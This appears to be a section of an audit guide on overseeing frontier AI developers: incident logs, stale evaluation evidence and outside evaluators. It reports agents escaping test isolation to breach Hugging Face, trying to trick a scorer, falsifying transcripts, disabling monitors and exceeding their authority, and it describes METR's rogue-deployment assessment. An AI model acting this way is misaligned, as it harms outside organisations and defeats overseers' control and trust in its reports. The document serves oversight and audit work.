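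### Reviews of real use

Reviews of real use can reveal behaviour that evaluators would not think to test for. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a review in which an AI judge looks for misbehaviour in conversations with users. In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user questioned this several times, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

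The reviews most relevant to catastrophic risk cover agents working inside the developer. Before July, OpenAI's monitors read models' written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. They did not run on the hacking tests that led to the July intrusion. High overall coverage gives little assurance if the unmonitored work involves the most capable models and the fewest safeguards. An auditor should ask for a list of everything the monitors do not cover, including which model is involved in each case and what it can access.

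A lack of alerts can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to the state, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor can have someone stage a harmless violation at an unannounced time and check whether the alert reaches a person.

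### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

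*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group, although OpenAI found that some agents refused.

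The figure of 700 shows that the behaviour can occur on a large scale. To calculate a rate, an auditor also needs to know how many agents could have behaved this way. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands", which is treated in the table as between 20,000 and 90,000.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched in these tests | 20,000 to 90,000 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
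| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board as the attack grew | 533 | Over 90% |

All three rates are accurate, but they measure different things. The first is the most relevant to how often an agent in a test like this will attack an outsider, while the last is more relevant to what an agent will do once it meets others that are already attacking. None of them applies to ordinary use of the same models.

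Because the agents also influenced each other, the intrusion is statistically closer to a single event involving many agents than to 700 independent cases. A company that ran the tests again might see no attack, or a larger one.

About 95% of the participating agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how likely the two models were to take part also requires knowing how many agents of each were launched. If Sol made up 5% of the agents launched, the two models were equally likely to take part, but if it made up half, Sol was much less likely to.

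The agents under investigation had tampered with some of the incident's records, a problem auditors rarely meet elsewhere. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had falsified. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones. An auditor should check that the company keeps a separate record of agents' actions that the agents cannot access.

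The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any, and they did catch ordinary errors. Repeating part of the analysis with a model from another developer would be a useful check.

### The test environment as a control

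A company that tests models for dangerous abilities relies on the test environment to contain any harmful actions, so an auditor should examine that environment as a safeguard.

Isolation mattered in July, but so did the design of the test, which probably made the incident more likely. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks that seemed impossible rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods. An auditor can ask whether anyone checked that the tasks were solvable, and whether an agent could stop and report a broken task without losing marks.

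OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is poor evidence of how it would perform on the next one. The auditor should ask for results on incidents that OpenAI did not use to tune the system.

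The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured with its production set-up should be interpreted with similar care. The same reduction in July would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, but a single agent had started the main message board. Even a very low rate of misbehaviour per agent may be too high when agents can recruit each other.

Anthropic's tests have also harmed outsiders. In July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found that its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. An auditor can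 compare a test's approved configuration with the one used, and find out who has authority to stop the test if they differ.

### When a company learns of an incident

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. If its management had declared at the end of July that it knew of no unauthorised access to government systems, it could have been telling the truth, but a board that concluded there had been none would have been wrong.

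An incident log therefore needs separate dates for when an incident happened, when the company first had evidence of it, when someone understood that evidence and when the company told others. Long gaps are common:

| Incident | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents posted thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
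| OpenAI agents shared working files over the public internet | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | July 2026 |
| An OpenAI model gained access to the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 |

The Hugging Face intrusion became public quickly because the victim noticed it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. The announcement came on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. A log built mostly from complaints will underrepresent incidents at organisations with weaker security, which may never notice an intruding agent.

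Delays in discovery can also make an incident trend look better than it is. Suppose a company usually discovers half of its incidents within one month and 80% within three. On 1 October, its log contains eight incidents from around the start of July and five from around the start of September. Dividing each count by the share usually discovered by then gives an estimate of ten for both periods, so there is no sign of improvement. Insurers make a similar correction for claims that customers have not yet reported. A company with few past incidents can make only a rough correction, but it should at least mark recent months as incomplete.

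### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants the court to order changes and impose financial penalties.

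California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's agents escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, a figure it attributes to OpenAI's statements to the state. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not answering detailed questions about the incidents.

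OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company would continue to share information with the attorney general's office.

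The complaint describes the 80 cases as losses of control, while The Vanguard USA quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack one of "at least 80 cyber incidents". A case in which an agent opened a forbidden website might count as a loss of control even if the agent attacked no one. An internal auditor at OpenAI could obtain the list and check which definition the company used, how serious each case was and how many test runs the count covers. Without this information, readers cannot tell from the figure whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than another developer's.

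### What to ask of an incident log

The auditor should check that the incident log is complete before counting its entries. Security tickets, monitoring alerts, emails from affected organisations and letters to regulators should all lead to entries, so the auditor can sample each type of record and look for the matching entries. The auditor should also interview staff, particularly if they are reluctant to report problems. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

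Two separate searches of the same records can give a rough idea of how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose an automated search finds 40 incidents, a manual review finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The manual review has found half of the automated search's 40 incidents. If it finds half of all incidents, its own 30 imply a total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two searches together have found 50 incidents, so about ten are probably missing. This estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same kind of incident, such as one that left no written reasoning, the number missing is higher.

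Severity rules decide which incidents reach senior managers and the public. The German wiki episode shows how a large incident can fall outside the reporting categories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode fits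 neither category.

OpenAI published new reporting rules on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The most serious incidents may also be the most complex, so an auditor should check how long cases stay in that category and who approves each delay. A second person could also grade the severity of a sample of incidents, without seeing the original grades, to test whether the severity rules give consistent results.

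OpenAI released six case reports with the rules and warned that the reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. An auditor should not let a board paper present published cases as a complete count.

Near misses deserve their own entries because they can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the hacking tests, but the agents had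 rebuilt their message board by 8 July.

If a log had linked the May observation to the July outage, someone might have kept the tests switched off. The auditor can trace a few past near misses to see who received each report, what they already knew and whether they had authority to stop the work. Severity grades should also reflect what could plausibly have happened, since a grade based only on actual damage would have put the May observation near the bottom.

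The last thing to check is follow-up, and a closed ticket is not enough to show that the causes of an incident were addressed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the causes. A fix that only blocks the route the agents used does not remove their tendency to look for another.

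OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they are given tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. An auditor can test this rule with unannounced drills and by comparing the times of past alerts and pauses. In September, after OpenAI had announced these measures, an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, and the company stopped the affected training run. The auditor should ask how long the agent had access before anyone noticed, and whether OpenAI had marked that kind of gap as fixed after July.

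## Checking whether the evidence is still current

A company can design a test well, score it correctly and still end up with evidence about a model it no longer uses. To check for this, an auditor dates the evidence and the decisions that relied on it.

### Six dates for every model

For each model, the auditor needs to know when the team saved the checkpoint it tested, when testing finished, when staff began using the model for their own work, when the company decided to release the model, when the company published its report, and when the audit ended. A system card may give some of these dates. The others come from training logs, access records and meeting minutes.

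Suppose a company saves a checkpoint on 1 March and lets staff use it from 8 March. It finishes its tests on 22 March, trains the model further, and on 5 April saves the version it will release. A committee approves the release on 12 April, the company publishes the system card on 20 April, and internal audit issues its report on 31 July.

| Gap | Length | Failure it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use began to test finished | 14 days | *Use before testing*: staff give work and access to a model whose dangers nobody has measured |
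| Checkpoint tested to checkpoint released | 35 days | *Testing an earlier checkpoint*: further training may have added abilities that nobody looked for |
| Test finished to decision taken | 21 days | *An overtaken result*: someone may have found better prompts or tools in the meantime |
| Decision taken to report published | 8 days | *Late disclosure*: outsiders learn the reasons after they could have challenged them |
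| Report published to audit completed | 102 days | *Late assurance*: the board gets an opinion on a model the company may have replaced |

A model used internally before it is tested can do harm before anyone discusses releasing it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI later withdrew the model. The auditor should therefore count internal use from the first day that anyone outside the evaluation team could give the model work, even if management calls that period a trial.

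A model may already be using tools during training, before anyone can finish testing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. If a company adopts the proposed rule, the auditor can record the date of each decision to continue and check which checkpoint the documents describe.

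Auditors also need to know when each safeguard took effect. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. An auditor would ask how much of that work had gone unmonitored before then.

Test results from an earlier checkpoint can still apply to the released model, depending on what the company changed after testing. If the company only added classifiers, the weights are the same, and a finding that the model lacks an ability still holds. If the company trained the model further, the finding needs new evidence. The team can rerun the hardest tasks on the released version, with enough attempts to detect a meaningful difference, and repeat the whole suite if the scores have changed.

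The decision may have several dates. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Results that arrive between the recommendation and the approval deserve attention, because the leaders may have acted on advice that did not reflect those results.

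A late review can still be useful. On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic its review of the February argument about AI research. By then, Anthropic's staff were already working with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's criticisms of the survey still mattered because Anthropic could use the same method again, but METR's judgement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low did not cover the newer model.

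### How fast a result ages

One way to express the age of a capability result is to compare it with the growth in METR's time horizons. If horizons double every D months, a horizon measured t months ago is this fraction of the current one:

2^(−t/D)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of AI systems' time horizon at roughly four months. At that rate, six-month-old evidence describes a system with about a third of the current horizon (2^(−1.5)), and year-old evidence describes one with an eighth (2^(−3)). METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. At that rate, the fraction falls to about a quarter after six months and a seventeenth after a year.

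| Doubling time | After 7 weeks | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 85% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 4 months | 76% | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 89 days | 68% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. In the same METR update, the doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, so a year-old time horizon is about a seventh of the current one. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, describes growth of about tenfold a year. All of these figures come from largely the same measurements.

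METR later corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. This changes the trend only slightly. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so the doubling time becomes about 93 days if the first value stays the same.

These calculations are illustrative. The trend follows the best models from any developer, whereas a single company's models improve in jumps with each release. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the trend is weak evidence about biology, where the largest novice trial used mid-2025 models and nobody has measured a comparable doubling time. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing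 power.

The risk of catastrophe also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's horizon. A small improvement can matter more than a large one if it removes the last obstacle to an attack. An auditor can use the formula to judge how soon a team should repeat a test, but not to update the old score. If a model had a two-hour horizon a year ago, the company cannot report 16 hours for its successor without measuring it.

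The auditor should ask what has changed since a test before asking how long ago it was run. A six-month-old result may still hold if the model's weights, tools and users have not changed, but a result from last week is out of date if the company replaced the model yesterday.

Evidence about behaviour also goes out of date, although it has no doubling time. OpenAI acknowledges the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

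### Audit cycles and model cycles

The top model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has changed 17 times since February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed there for just over three months, longer than any model except GPT-4.

Gomez and colleagues give a slower pace for the industry, with major releases roughly every 110 days. The table compares both figures with how long different kinds of review take. The illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues lists 100 days of resources for the cyber evaluation audit. These are days of staff time, so two auditors working full time would need ten weeks, and four would need five, if they could divide the work evenly.

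| Review | Time on the calendar | Number of seven-week leads | Number of 110-day release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit cycle | 365 days | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Quarterly cycle | 91 days | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 auditor-days, two people | 70 days | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 auditor-days, four people | 35 days | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rapid review | 42 to 56 days | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

A rapid review that starts the day a model takes the lead will therefore finish about when a typical model loses it. Embedded outside assessments are no quicker. Apollo Research's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

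The seven-week figure covers all developers, so it doesn't show how often any one company replaces its own model. A competitor's new model doesn't invalidate findings about the company's own model, but it can weaken or strengthen the argument that a release adds little risk because equally capable models are already available. For all other evidence, the auditor should use the company's own release dates. Anthropic published at least five system cards between June and November 2026, so an annual audit of a single model there would miss most of its releases.

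It would be better to audit the evaluation method thoroughly once a year and add a short check at each release than to speed up every audit. Faster audits would not solve the problem, because the safety staff who answer auditors' questions also run the tests. The short check covers the dates, the hashes, any departure from the method and any new ability the method was not designed for. It can be done in days, but it supports only the conclusion that the team followed a method the auditor has already examined.

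This works because findings about methods, systems and governance usually stay current longer than findings about models. Release committees and logging, for example, change only when the company decides to change them.

In 2026 the companies made such decisions often. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and later changed the wording of CB-2. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services, tightened network restrictions and moved work to new environments, so a June audit of its research systems would have described systems that no longer existed by autumn. Fast hiring can also make evidence about governance out of date, because new teams depart from established procedures and reporting lines. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's doubling of its workforce to 1,300 in 2025.

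A finding about systems or governance may stay accurate for a year and then become outdated in a day. It helps if the auditor states in the report which changes would make each finding outdated. For example, a conclusion about a release committee could stop applying when its membership or the framework changes, and one about a test environment could stop applying when engineers change its network settings.

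Internal auditors also need to review the audit plan more often than they repeat the audits in it. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing the plan at least quarterly. Revising a plan takes little effort, mostly the chief audit executive's time, and Gomez and colleagues consider periodic updates the minimum for a frontier developer. In their example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model, but in November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have set aside too little time for cyber misuse.

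Continuous, automated auditing can shorten the delay further, and it spares staff from answering the same request every month. Checks like these would have the most value for the timeline:

- alert the auditor when a new checkpoint gets internal users or access to tools without a completed test record
- compare the hash of the model in production with the one in the evaluation log after every update
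- flag any evaluation plan that predates the current wording of the safety framework
- report when a score approaches the level at which the test stops being informative

Such automated checks can show within minutes that a test is missing, but they cannot show that a completed test was any good. They also need to be separate from management's own monitoring. For example, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. That monitoring is a control, and the auditor's automated check would look for periods when it was switched off or nobody responded to it.

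### When a test stops ruling anything out

A test can give good evidence that one model lacks an ability, but if the next model saturates the test, the company can no longer use it to show that the new model lacks the ability. The old result remains valid for the old model. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a test that was informative at one annual audit may not be at the next.

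METR's experience shows how quickly this can happen. According to METR (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The January update increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A measured horizon below that level could support a claim that a model was unable to do longer work, but once a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, METR cannot reliably say how long it is.

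An auditor can estimate the date of saturation in advance. If a model's current horizon is H and the test is reliable up to C, the time left is

D × log₂(C/H)

METR's January table gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. Reaching the suite's limit of 16 hours (960 minutes) would take another log₂(960/214), or 2.17, doublings. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, models would reach the limit in about November 2026. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in late April, and at 89 days, in mid-February. Mythos Preview reached it in March.

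The calculation has the benefit of hindsight, because METR revised its figure for GPT-5 after August 2025. Still, an auditor who relied only on the seven-month trend would have expected the suite to give useful results for about eight months longer than it did. It is safer to plan for the fastest plausible trend.

The team also needs time to build a replacement. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy range. If a replacement takes L months, work on it should start when the horizon reaches

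C × 2^(−L/D)

If the limit is 16 hours and the work takes five months, a team would need to start by the time models reach a time horizon of 6.7 hours, assuming the horizon doubles every four months, or 4.9 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5 was already at 320 minutes (5.3 hours) in METR's January table, so on the faster trend a team that had not yet started was late.

Trends can miss a sudden jump, so the auditor should also look for warning signs in the results. One sign is that reasonable ways of analysing the same data begin to give different results. METR (2026) reported in March that, as its task suite saturated, its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis. The correction of up to 20% was an example. The auditor can ask the team to analyse each new model's results in two or three ways and record how much the answers differ.

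Counting the tasks that still separate the best models also helps. If a model passes half of 31 independent long tasks, the 95% margin on its success rate is about 18 percentage points. With 14 tasks, it was 26 points. Once only three or four tasks remain unsolved, one scoring error can change the conclusion, so the auditor should have someone check those tasks by hand.

A company cannot assume that outsiders will notice in time that its evidence is out of date. METR warns that, with its limited capacity, it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release or not at all. Without a replacement test, the company may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as Anthropic's staff survey in February.

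### Time pressure and the pauses of 2026

Some evidence takes a fixed amount of time to collect. The 2025 laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, longer than the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index, and more computing power would not have made the cells grow much faster. If a company shortens its testing, it is likely to cut human trials and expert red-teaming first, because it can finish automated tests overnight. Human trials and expert red-teaming also provide the most information about whether a model gives practical help with weapons.

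Complaints that OpenAI puts speed before safety go back several years. Fortune (2025) reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research team on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

David Robinson made a more specific criticism in October 2026, just after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other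 fields, and to develop new science before building much more capable systems, Mint reports.

Robinson's criticism is relevant to an auditor because he oversaw the documents that present the evidence. If his 12 launches were spread evenly over his time at OpenAI, they came every three and a half months, close to the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite. The press accounts describe his criticism of pace and culture, but do not include how long any test lasted or which tests the company cut short. His criticism gives an auditor good reason to look for time pressure, but does not establish that a particular result is wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's culture in its suit.

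OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so several times that year:

- In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as wanting to "take the time necessary" to meet its standards.
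- In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results.

These pauses show that OpenAI will accept delays, at least after an incident or an alarming result. Robinson criticized the ordinary pace of launches, when nothing has yet forced the company to stop, so both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI says its newer requirements for evidence during training also slow releases. If those requirements apply to every model, they would address part of his criticism.

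The September pause did not necessarily improve the evidence, because it covered evaluations as well as training. It kept the models from changing but left less opportunity to test them. In August, OpenAI also rebuilt its test environments. An agent's score from before the rebuild may depend on network access that the new environment blocks, so the team should repeat important tests before comparing old and new scores.

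An internal auditor can look for time pressure by comparing launches. For each launch, the auditor counts the days between the final checkpoint and the launch decision, lists which planned tests the team had finished by then and which it dropped, and checks whether management set the launch date before testing began. Better automation can save weeks, so a shorter test period is not a finding in itself. But if the automated tests stay the same across launches while the expert reviews shrink or finish after the decision, the auditor has evidence that the schedule determined how much testing the company did.

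## Relying on the work of outside evaluators

Few internal audit teams employ a virologist or someone who can break into a hardened network, and no team can repeat every test before a release. A chief audit executive must therefore rely on outside specialists for part of the evidence. Standard 9.5 permits this, but the IIA requires a documented basis for relying on them, and internal audit remains responsible for its own conclusions. If an auditor passes an outside evaluator's finding on to the board and the evaluator missed a dangerous ability, the auditor has to be able to explain why relying on the finding was reasonable.

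### Six questions about someone else's work

The IIA asks auditors to consider a provider's conflicts of interest, reporting relationships, experience, methods and findings. For an evaluation of a frontier model, these factors lead to six questions:

- *Competence.* Did the people who did the work have the skills this claim requires? A team that is good at measuring software work may have no chemist.
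- *Independence.* Who paid, who can end the relationship, and what else does the evaluator sell to the company?
- *Scope.* Which claim did the evaluator test, and who chose it?
- *Access.* Which models, records and staff could the evaluator reach, and what did it request but not get?
- *Time.* How long did the evaluator have, and what did it leave out in order to finish?
- *Freedom to publish.* Who could change or block the report, and could the evaluator disclose that they had done so?

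An evaluator's competence can go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An evaluator who still tests models this way may miss what a model can do as an agent with tools.

NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A four-day evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding nothing in four days is much weaker evidence that it has none than finding nothing in 20. An auditor could therefore rely on a short evaluation that found a dangerous ability but not on one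 that found nothing.

Investigations of incidents can be just as rushed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face intrusion at first had two days on site. Two further invitations brought the total to six. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

An evaluator's freedom to publish matters to internal auditors, even though they can usually read the unpublished version. An evaluator that needs management's approval for its text may soften it, and directors who read only the published version cannot tell whether it has. The auditor should get the full report directly from the evaluator and compare it with the published version.

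Some ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. People with the right skills have often worked with the developers or know their staff. An auditor can ask for a list of these ties and judge whether any could have affected the evaluators' conclusion.

If a report does not justify relying on it, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) says internal auditors can either retest the work and gather more information or do the work independently. The IIA also suggests an assurance map, a table that matches the company's main risks to the people who give assurance on each. The map makes it easy to see when several evaluators cover the same risk and nobody covers another. The IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025) covers how to document the level of assurance each provider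 gives.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Most outside evaluations concern one model shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, instead covers the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether these companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

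The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

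METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents were good at software work that is easy to check, but much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on motive came mainly from incidents, some of which the companies had reported to METR privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or appear to finish, the work. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged tests of models' inclinations, so its conclusion does not depend much on whether models recognise such tests.

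To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and monitors can read that reasoning, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

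METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's progress report for March to June explains that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

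The reassuring half of this conclusion assumes the company investigates. An internal auditor can test that assumption by finding out what would trigger an investigation, who could order one and how long past ones took to start. OpenAI's response to the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion suggests a company can have the evidence and still not act on it.

The auditor should also check whether monitors can still read what the models are planning. METR's conclusion about the models from February and March cannot be extended without new evidence to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded such monitors better than its predecessor in some tests.

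### What the companies could withhold

METR's agreements did not let the companies approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their feedback. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

A company could leave the pilot without an announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers of the public report cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. An auditor at one of the four participants can ask whether management considered leaving, and why.

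Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says these affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

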